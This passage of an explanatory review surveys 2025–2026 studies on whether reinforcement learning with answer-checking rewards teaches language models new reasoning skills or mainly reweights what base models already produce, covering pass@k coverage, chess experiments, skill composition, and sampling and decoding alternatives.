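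They also offer an explanation for why rewarding answers improves reasoning. Let sound reasoning lead to a correct answer with probability $a$, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $b$. If a share $s$ of responses has sound reasoning, the average reward is $sa+(1-s)b$. A response with sound reasoning then beats the average by

$$a-\big(sa+(1-s)b\big)=(1-s)(a-b),$$

which is positive, and one with unsound reasoning falls short by $s(a-b)$. GRPO will therefore tend to make sound reasoning more common, although the checker never looks at it. The argument breaks down for problems where a faulty shortcut reliably gives the right answer. It also says nothing against reweighting. If $s$ is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce, so the theorem explains how RL promotes good reasoning that the model already produces.

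After 180 steps of the training run in the same paper, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of those answers. A checker that reads only the final answer cannot detect those flaws.

### Longer training on more varied tasks

ProRL, an NVIDIA-led project published at NeurIPS in 2025, is the best-known response to the crossing curves. According to Wen and colleagues, its researchers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, usually mathematics, and had stopped before the models really began to explore. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from R1's responses, for much longer with GRPO. To keep it exploring, they loosened the upper clipping bound, skipped problems that gave no training signal, and kept a KL penalty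 but periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. They reported that such training expands what a model can solve.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then tested the ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per problem on some puzzles. Four of the ProRL researchers took part. The team counted the problems each model solved at least once, rather than comparing averages, and also tested other pairs of models before and after RL.

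| Model after RL | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses among rarely solved problems, but it should produce them in about equal numbers, and ProRL lost roughly four times as many problems as it gained.

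ProRL solved problems that its starting model had failed at every attempt. Version 2 gained 48 such problems, 39 of them outside mathematics. On some puzzles, including one-dimensional pattern puzzles and a graph-colouring task with 20 vertices, version 1 remained ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts. On a different graph-colouring task, it was right 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On problems about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% on one attempt, compared with the starting model's 4%, but within 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%.

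Lucky guesses may have inflated the mathematics figures. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and version 1 solved 83%, but random guessing would be expected to produce the right answer to practically all of them in that many attempts. Wu and colleagues warn that their checks may accept a correct answer whatever the reasoning behind it, and that even rare mistaken acceptances add up. They also found that RL had made ProRL's final answers much less varied. A model that gives fewer different answers has fewer chances to be right by luck, so some of the problems that version 1 missed may be ones the starting model had only guessed correctly.

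Guessing might explain part of the puzzle results. The starting model overtook ProRL on counting legs and naming family relationships, where the answer is a number or a word or two. ProRL kept its lead on graph colouring with 20 vertices, where an answer must give every vertex a colour. But this is speculation, and ProRL had no lasting lead on other tasks with long answers.

Wu and colleagues tracked coverage during a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88% to 80% over 300 steps. At step 30, the model solved 13 problems it hadn't solved before RL and no longer solved 22 that it had. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025, the model solved more problems than at the start for a time, then fewer. Longer training was not enough by itself to widen coverage in this run. It is unknown whether ProRL's resets and other precautions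 slowed such losses, because nobody has compared long runs that differ only in those precautions.

### Help with problems the model always fails

Since GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, two projects gave the model some help.

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) first measured how much ordinary RL relies on problems the model could already sometimes solve. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. They then looked at problems that a model got wrong before RL, when always choosing its most likely token, and right afterwards. If the original model had solved such a problem at least once in 16 random attempts, they called the improvement self-distillation, and otherwise capability gain.

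Both self-distillation and new capabilities appeared in every model, and self-distillation accounted for most of the improvement at every size. The split depends heavily on the choice of 16 attempts as the cutoff. A problem that the original model solves one time in ten has a 19% chance of going unsolved in 16 attempts, and would then count as a new capability. But the trained model had to solve the problem on its single most likely attempt, so a problem that went from practically impossible to a 20% success rate would usually not count at all. The study shows that most of RL's gains came from problems the model could already solve within 16 attempts, which fits the reweighting view well.

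The Scale researchers then built Guide, a variant of GRPO that adds hints. GPT-4o wrote the hints from human solutions, giving general direction but not the solution. The model gets a hint only after all its attempts at a problem have failed. If it then succeeds, a correction to the update makes that response more likely for the original prompt, without the hint.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
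|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| Guide | 51.0% | 70.2% |

The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO raised pass@16 by nine points, and hints added another three. The gain from GRPO doesn't conflict with the crossing curves, since base models often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up. On AIME 2025, the base model solved 4 of 30 problems within 16 attempts, while the GRPO model solved 9 and the Guide model 14. On AIME 2024, GRPO did slightly better than Guide. When the model received hints on every problem, pass@16 dropped to 60%, perhaps because it came to depend on them. Nath and colleagues did not test Guide at hundreds of attempts, where the loss of coverage usually appears.

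Cai and colleagues did so in June 2026, with stronger help. They repeated three steps over three rounds:

1. Sample 256 attempts at each training problem to find those the model rarely or never solves.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH. Plain RL without the teacher lowered it by half a point. The total number of problems unsolved within 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350 over the five models. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 and failed on 38 that the base models had solved, whereas Wu and colleagues had found more losses than gains.

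The result is less convincing because the starting scores are hard to believe. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a reasoning model that Wen and colleagues considered good enough to judge competition solutions. Before training, it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on one attempt and 17% within 256 attempts, fewer than the 23% expected from blind guessing. Something must have prevented it from giving answers, possibly a tight limit on response length. If so, training may have taught it to finish within the limit, which is useful but isn't a new ability to reason. The paper also gives two different pass@1 scores on MATH for the same trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, 63.9% and 46.1%.

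The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are more plausible, with pass@256 on AIME 2024 rising from 47% to 60%. Even there, the gain is hard to credit to RL because the model was also given the teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues compared their method with plain RL, but they report no results for models given those solutions without RL afterwards. A few dozen solutions are very little data compared with ordinary distillation, so RL presumably did much to extend what the model learned from them to other problems. The experiment shows that RL can build on outside help, but it leaves open whether the model needed that help.

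### Why the results differ

The number of attempts allowed per problem explains a good part of the disagreement. RL models tend to solve more problems than their base models at 16 attempts and fewer at several hundred, so a study's choice of limit can determine whether RL appears to help. Results also depend on what counts as a solution. Wen and colleagues compared the same two models on AIME both ways and found that RL's advantage disappeared when they counted any correct answer but persisted when they also required sound reasoning.

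The other important difference is whether training gives the model outside information. Distillation from R1 widened coverage, and so did the teacher's solutions in the curriculum study. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, supervised fine-tuning kept or widened coverage on all six benchmarks at 256 attempts, while DAPO narrowed it on four and widened it on the two AIME exams. On Minerva, DAPO solved more problems than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt (41% against 36%) but fewer within 256 (55% against 67%). But fine-tuning on human solutions lowered pass@16 in the Scale study, possibly because people write mathematics very differently from the model.

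How many new problems a model can solve after RL depends on the starting model. Wu and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, a model with one billion parameters, on mathematics with 256 attempts per problem. After RL, it solved 83 problems it could not solve before, far more than any model in the table above, but it no longer solved 104 that it had solved before. A weak model has many problems just out of reach, whereas the 14-billion-parameter models had already solved most of the test problems. The type of task also matters. Mathematics makes up much of the training data of models such as Qwen2.5-Math, and most of the new solutions after ProRL training were outside mathematics. But 113 problems outside mathematics were also lost, so unfamiliar tasks brought more gains, but not more gains than losses.

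Some of the variation has no good explanation yet. In the curriculum study, plain RL with the same method and training problems raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37% but lowered Llama 3.1's on MATH from 74% to 55%. The AIME gain starts from a score below blind guessing and may again reflect unfinished answers, but that can't explain the drop on MATH. It is also unclear why ProRL gained lasting leads on some puzzles and lost ground on others within a single run. None of these studies had a complete record of what their models saw in pretraining, so they can't show whether a newly solved problem required something new or something the model had never been prompted to use.

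### When coverage matters

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, and say that it isn't meant to measure practical usefulness. Pass@k counts a correct answer even if the user couldn't tell which answer was correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 256 attempts will produce about two or three correct answers, but picking one attempt at random still succeeds only 1% of the time. A majority vote works only if the correct answer is the most common. For a user who can't check the answers, an RL model that is right half the time is far more useful, even if it can no longer solve some problems that the base model occasionally solves.

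Coverage is useful when a reliable checker exists. A program can run tests on thousands of attempts, and a proof assistant can verify formal proofs. Users can then use computing time instead of their own judgement to find the base model's rare successes. However, the rarer these are, the better the checker has to be. Suppose it wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in a thousand. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong, compared with about one in a thousand if the model is right half the time.

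Coverage also matters to developers who plan further RL, because a model learns directly only from problems it sometimes solves. If the first round of training makes a solution extremely rare, the second round has almost no chance to reinforce it. In the curriculum study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at first failed all 256 attempts on 113 of its 1,948 training problems. After three rounds, the number had fallen to 45, so 68 more problems could contribute to training if the next run sampled enough attempts to include some successes.

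## Experiments in which the pretraining data are known

Outsiders can't tell whether a public model first learned a method during pretraining or RL, because they don't know everything in its training data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement about RL to this uncertainty.

Some researchers pretrain small models on data they have chosen, so they know what the models have seen. Others take an existing model and invent a task that is unlikely to appear in its training text. This lets them use larger models, but they can be less sure that the task is new to the model.

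### Chess from pretraining to RL

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose chess because human games are plentiful and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in games from the website Lichess. To keep the models from memorising answers, they removed every game that contained a position from the puzzles they used later.

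They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles with written-out reasoning. A pretrained model proposed several continuations of the game, and a chess engine picked the best one as the answer. The models therefore reason in chess moves rather than words. Finally, they trained the models with RL, using GRPO, on about 62,000 puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move matched the puzzle's only correct solution and 0 otherwise.

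From 36 such runs, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, Shen and colleagues derived a joint scaling law for pretraining and RL:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

$R$ is the success rate on one attempt, $C$ the compute spent on RL, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount, $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts human games it hasn't seen. $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. In words, pretraining loss determines how well the model does after the reference amount of RL, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed amount, $g$, to the success rate. The fitted functions have the forms

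$$f(L)=a+b\,e^{-cL},\qquad g(N,T)=u+v\log_{10}T+w\log_{10}N.$$

The first function is steep. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the fitted success rate after the same amount of RL is 24% for a model with a loss of 0.50 and 43% for one with a loss of 0.45. In the second function, the amount of pretraining data matters more than model size. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds a little under two percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

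The law has no ceiling because it approximates only the middle of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found. The RL runs on the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to estimate the ceiling as well. The estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% over ten runs and was higher when pretraining had gone better. All ten runs used the same model size and RL method, so this variation is good evidence that pretraining limits the performance RL can reach.

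When Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the other 35, the typical error was about two percentage points. The error rose to about five points when they predicted the largest of the four models from the smaller ones, so applying the law to models thousands of times larger would be speculative. However, they found the same pattern in a language model with about a billion parameters that they pretrained on mostly mathematical text.

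### How much compute to spend on RL

When pretraining and RL shared a fixed budget, the best results at small budgets came from devoting nearly all of it to pretraining, because RL couldn't make up for a weak start. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less and the best share for RL rose. In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted law gives a rise from about 20% to 28% as the best model size grows from 50 to 680 million parameters. Splits close to the optimum do almost as well, so the upward trend matters more than the exact percentages. AI companies' estimated spending has also shifted toward RL, though the chess results don't show what their shares should be.

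These results are for success on one attempt. Pass@16 rose during RL for the smallest model, but for the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 further than the same compute spent on RL. Yue and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in public models. Since it also appears when the pretraining data are known, unknown data can't be the only reason for it.

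### What happened to individual moves

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every move before and after RL. They did this for a 50-million-parameter model, using the fine-tuned version as the starting point.

They first tested whether RL simply sharpened the model's preferences by the same amount everywhere. In that case, the probability of each move $a$ would follow

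$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a)^{\alpha},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha=2$, a move that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. The best single value after 750 steps was 1.35, and it explained only 17% of the change. This rules out uniform sharpening but not reweighting in the sense of Korbak and colleagues. Uniform sharpening can never change the order of the moves, whereas reweighting by reward can lift a correct move from 2% past a wrong one at 60%.

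Three kinds of change stood out.

| Change | Before RL | After RL | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a preferred correct move | Correct move among the top three | Still there, with a higher probability | Easy puzzles |
| Raising a rare correct move | Correct move outside the top three and below 5% | Correct move among the top three | Hard puzzles |
| Strengthening a wrong move | Correct move outside the top three | Still outside, and the wrong favourite is more likely | Hard puzzles |

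In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the right move the most likely, although a different wrong move kept substantial probability. Shen and colleagues think pass@16 stayed flat because RL finds correct moves on some hard puzzles and reinforces mistakes on others.

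The word "rare" overstates how unlikely these moves are. A model that gives a move a probability of 4% will play it at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time, and in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time. Raising the probability of such a move is useful but doesn't prove a new ability. The case for a new ability is stronger with puzzles that need several moves in a row. If each of three moves has a probability of 4%, the model finds the whole solution in about 6 of every 100,000 attempts. But showing that RL had made such puzzles newly solvable would require far more than 16 attempts per puzzle.

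RL also led the models to consider more and better candidate moves in their reasoning, but they didn't look further ahead and still had trouble with lines longer than five moves.

### Problems just beyond the pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues controlled the difficulty of the pretraining data. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which others, and measured difficulty by the number of operations each problem required. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, so lucky guesses couldn't inflate the scores.

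| Test problems | Base model within 128 attempts | What RL changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | pass@1 rose, pass@128 did not, whatever the training range |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | pass@128 rose after RL on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | pass@128 rose after RL on 11–14 operations |

In the last row, RL on problems the model could sometimes solve also improved it on longer problems that it had almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds ability when pretraining has left room for it and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence".

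They think this reconciles the conflicting studies. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, whereas studies that found large gains often used unfamiliar tasks. This is probably part of the answer, but the first row of the table supports it only weakly, because pass@128 could hardly rise on problems where the base model was already near 100%. In the training run by Yue and colleagues, the base model left about 30% of held-out problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and RL still didn't widen coverage. Those problems may have been too hard rather than too familiar.

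A second experiment tested whether skills carry over to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers at a school. During pretraining, the model saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to carry the skills over. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, though 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is still 100 million.

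Zhang and colleagues also added a stage of ordinary next-token training between pretraining and RL, using problems like those in the RL stage. With the same total compute, this beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. RL was therefore not always the best use of compute, even for extending what the model could do.

### Combining skills the model already has

In Zhang's experiments, the longer problems required more of the same operations. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether RL can teach a model to combine skills, using functions that transform strings of letters. For example, $f$ might move the first letter to the end and $g$ might put the string in capitals, so that $g(f(\text{abcd}))$ is BCDA. The model first learned each function separately.

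After RL on combinations of functions, the model could handle combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions when it had trained only on pairs. The skill transferred to a different task on which the model hadn't practised combining skills, provided it already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities. If RL had only brought out an existing habit of combining functions, next-token training might have brought it out too.

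The results depended heavily on what the model practised. In a blog version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions made the model good at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. After RL, models often reached more than 69% accuracy on each of two skills but usually failed when a problem needed both. Their accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while practising those skills separately may not be enough to solve combined tasks.

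Once a model has begun to combine skills, RL can improve its ability to do so. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that, after RL on the number game Countdown, models solved larger problems than they had trained on and used solutions with new structures, though some deeply nested structures remained difficult. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused Yuan's string functions and found that RL after supervised training on combinations improved accuracy for chains of several lengths.

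It is less clear whether RL can get a model to start combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on problems with three to five parts improved a model that knew the individual skills only if its fine-tuning data had included two-part problems. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan's. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string functions. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy, while supervised training on combinations reached about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%. Most of the gain therefore came from supervised training, whereas Yuan and colleagues credit RL. One possible reason for the difference is that a model gets a chain of two functions right by luck often enough to learn from it, but almost never a chain of four.

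### Ten steps in a row

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained models on single steps in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, but got a different result. They invented notations for four algebraic systems. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 of a base-7 number, so going forward "ad" (3) and back "ef" (33) is the same as going back "ec" (30). They trained public Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

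Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and these averaged 60%. The notation was new, but the pretraining data surely included the underlying arithmetic. RL also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

Wang and colleagues explain the gains by multiplication. If a chain has $n$ steps, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole chain succeeds with probability $p^n$. For ten steps this gives:

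| Success rate per step | Success rate for ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 35% |

A model that gets each step right with probability 0.3 needs about 170,000 attempts on average to complete the ten-step chain once, so RL on the whole chain would almost never see a success. RL on single steps avoids this problem because three in ten attempts already succeed. If it raises the success rate on each step to 0.9, the success rate on the whole chain rises from nearly zero to 35%.

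For each step, the improvement is sharpening, since the model already gave the right answer 30% of the time. Solving the whole chain is a new ability by any practical test, because the original model had only a 0.6% chance of solving it even once in 1,024 attempts. For this chain, the base model's coverage in a few hundred attempts was therefore not the limit of what RL could achieve, although RL still worked with steps the model could already take.

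The calculation assumes that the model always carries each result into the next step. If it does so only with probability $c$, the chain succeeds with probability $c\,p^n$. When $c$ is 0.1%, the chain succeeds only 0.1% of the time even if every step is perfect. This could explain why single-step training worked for Wang and colleagues and failed for Yuan and colleagues. Wang's models may have been able to work through problems in order but bad at the unfamiliar steps, while Yuan's could do the steps but not chain them. Raising $c$ from almost nothing would more plausibly count as a new skill than raising $p$ from 0.3. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies measured $c$ and $p$ separately.

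The same multiplication can make steady progress look sudden. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks where RL seems to stall and then succeeds. "Grokking" means that a model abruptly masters a task after a long period without visible progress. Shen and colleagues reported such transitions on some problems and outright failure on others. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate on each step from 0.3 to 0.5 brings the whole chain only to 0.1%, which looks like no progress, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32 points. A sudden jump in the score is therefore not by itself evidence that the model discovered something at that moment.

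### Unusual wording as a sign of new behaviour

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), Sullivan and Koller looked for signs of new behaviour in the wording of a model's reasoning. They define language drift as the KL divergence of a model's reasoning and answers from those that people would write. They prove that RL with a reward for correct answers puts no limit on this drift, because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is written. Supervised training does limit it, because the model is trained to match a fixed set of texts.

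Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift includes the answers, so a model can drift by becoming more accurate, even if its wording stays normal. If people get a question right 90% of the time and a model gets it right 99.9% of the time after identical reasoning, the model has drifted by about 0.37 nats. The theorem doesn't determine how much odd wording a given improvement requires, and they acknowledge that this probably varies by task.

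Their hypothesis is that the wording of a model's reasoning drifts when the model has to find new behaviour, but hardly changes when RL can elicit the behaviour from the base model. They tested this on GSM8K by training three small base models with RL and, separately, on written solutions. They measured how readable the reasoning was by showing part of it, without the question, to three other models and having them guess the answer it was leading to.

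| Base model | Correct before training | Correct after RL | Readability after RL, compared with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8% | 23% | Worse |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 3% | 12% | Worse |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% | 79% | About the same |

The starting figures include correct answers that the model followed with more questions of its own. Qwen often did this, so much of what it learned from RL was to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their wording drifted. The difference remained when Sullivan and Koller compared RL and supervised versions with similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models from separate RL runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models from separate supervised runs, which suggests that each RL run drifted in a different direction.

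The pattern fits the hypothesis, but three models and one set of problems are weak evidence, and the models differ in much more than how familiar the task was. A low score also doesn't show that the behaviour was missing. Llama already answered 8% of the questions correctly, so RL could reinforce correct reasoning from the start. Researchers could test the hypothesis properly by measuring drift in models like Zhang's, where they know which problems are new.

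## How small a change in the model produces the gain

The claim that RL changes a language model only lightly can mean that training alters little in the model, or that the alterations achieve little. The experiments so far have mostly measured what training achieves. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much it alters, by counting the tokens and parameters that RL changes and by trying to get the same gain with smaller changes.

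### Borrowing one token in 25

When Lin and colleagues compared chatbots with their base models in 2023, the base models only ranked tokens in text the chatbots had written. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Siyu Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the base model write most of the response itself. (Charlie Zhang, first author of the word-problem experiments, is a different person.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with GRPO for 460 steps, without supervised fine-tuning. The training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10.00% to 19.32% on the 120 problems of the AIME exams from 2022 to 2025.

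They then combined the two models in a single decoder, which builds a response as follows:

1. Both models read the prompt and the response so far, and each gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. If the two models have different first choices, the decoder uses the trained model's.
3. If the first choices agree, the decoder samples a token from the base model at a temperature of 0.6.
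4. Both models continue from the new token.

The first choices differed at about 4% of positions. The mixed responses were right 18.44% of the time and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL.

| Source of the responses | One attempt | Within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| …and made to use its own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
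| Mixed decoder | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Part of this success is built into the design. At every position, the mixed decoder's most likely token is the trained model's first choice, either because the decoder borrows it or because the base model has the same first choice. The experiment itself shows that the first choices rarely differ, and that the base model's looser sampling everywhere else does little damage. In the third row, which serves as a control, the decoder always takes the base model's first choice at the positions where the two models differ. This helps a little, but most of the benefit at those positions comes from taking the trained model's token.

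The first token has a surprisingly large effect. All 1,920 mixed responses began with "Alright", whereas the base model's most likely first token was usually "To" or "Assistant". Forcing only the base model's first token to be "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. One word probably can't supply any mathematics, so this part of the gain seems to be pure elicitation. The 35% is a rough figure, because forcing "Alright, I" gave 11.6% and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

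The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the replacements in these responses swapped one ordinary word for another, and only 2.6% involved openings or signs of reflection such as "Wait". Base models already reflect occasionally, but a rule that tried to make them do it more by inserting "Wait" at fixed points cut accuracy to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response. These rules were crude, but the results suggest that the trained model's advantage comes from choosing when to stop and check, along with many less visible choices.

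Within 256 attempts, the mixed decoder solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model it borrowed from and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short. The comparison also doesn't account for the extra compute the decoder uses by running both models at every step. Lucky guesses may have helped, because the decoder gave more distinct final answers than the trained model. But the base model gave still more and didn't score higher, so variety alone can't explain the lead. The useful choices RL teaches seem at least partly separable from the loss of variety that usually accompanies them. If so, the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found is a poor measure of the value of those choices.

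### Sharpening the base model without training

If RL only makes likely responses likelier, it should be possible to do the same by sampling differently from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. It draws each response $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(y)^{\alpha},$$

where $p(y)$ is its probability under the base model. This is the uniform sharpening from the chess study, applied to whole responses, and Karan and Du set $\alpha$ to 4.

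Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for what can follow. Suppose a response can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and only one possible continuation. Opening B has a probability of 60% and three equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with B has a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the model chooses B 84% of the time because B is the likelier opening. Power sampling with $\alpha=4$ chooses A 84% of the time because A leads to the likeliest complete response. In reasoning, this should help the model avoid likely steps that leave no good way to continue.

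Nobody can add up $p(y)^\alpha$ over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model generates some text, then regenerates everything after a random position. The algorithm keeps either the new version or the old one, with a probability that depends on how likely each version is. Repeating this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it needs no training, checker or reward. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one attempt were as follows.

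| | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, but lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. The RL run had used only mathematics, which makes power sampling's lead on programming less impressive. With a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling beat GRPO on all three of these tests, but RL had barely improved that model's mathematics score (from 40.0% to 40.6%).

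Zhang and colleagues retested power sampling with the same settings and a higher length limit. On MATH-500 it added between 2.4 and 3.5 points for three base models, or 18% to 27% of RL's gain. The two studies disagree less than these percentages suggest, because Zhang's baseline already sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and so included some of the improvement that Karan and Du gained by moving away from ordinary sampling. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent benefit. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on the 2025 exam, but only to the level it reached by always taking its most likely token, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with standard sampling.

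The algorithm may be partly to blame. On AIME it nearly doubled the share of responses without a final answer, from 12% to 22%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that the standard sampler is slow to reach its target distribution because it makes most of its rewrites at positions where the model has no real alternative. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution with a different method, matches or beats the original on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and runs 7 to 40 times faster. It wasn't tested on AIME, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm is to blame there. But even a perfect sampler couldn't reverse the order when the model gives a wrong response a higher probability than a correct one, whereas RL did so for moves in the chess experiments.

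### Training only where the model hesitates

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) claim that mathematical reasoning doesn't need RL at all. They compared four pairs of base and trained models and found that the two models in a pair ranked different tokens first at 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five. (The paper's text reports no exceptions, but its table shows 0.01% to 0.12%.) Disagreements clustered where the base model was uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities.

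They also replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and report that this reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. Both models always chose their most likely token in this test, so the procedure produces the trained model's own response and an exact match is expected.

The ReasonMaxxer method is a better test. It samples 20 responses from the base model for each of 150 problems and keeps 50 problems with both right and wrong answers. It then finds the high-entropy positions in those 1,000 responses. At these positions, training makes the tokens from correct responses more likely and those from wrong responses less likely. Everywhere else, a KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values. Training updates only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, while the base model's parameters stay fixed.

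ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2% for $5. Two public RL versions of the same model scored 41.0% and 48.5%, and the researchers estimated their costs at $600 and about $6,300. For the 32-billion-parameter version, ReasonMaxxer cost $25 and averaged 44.0%, slightly above the score of an RL version that cost an estimated $103,000.

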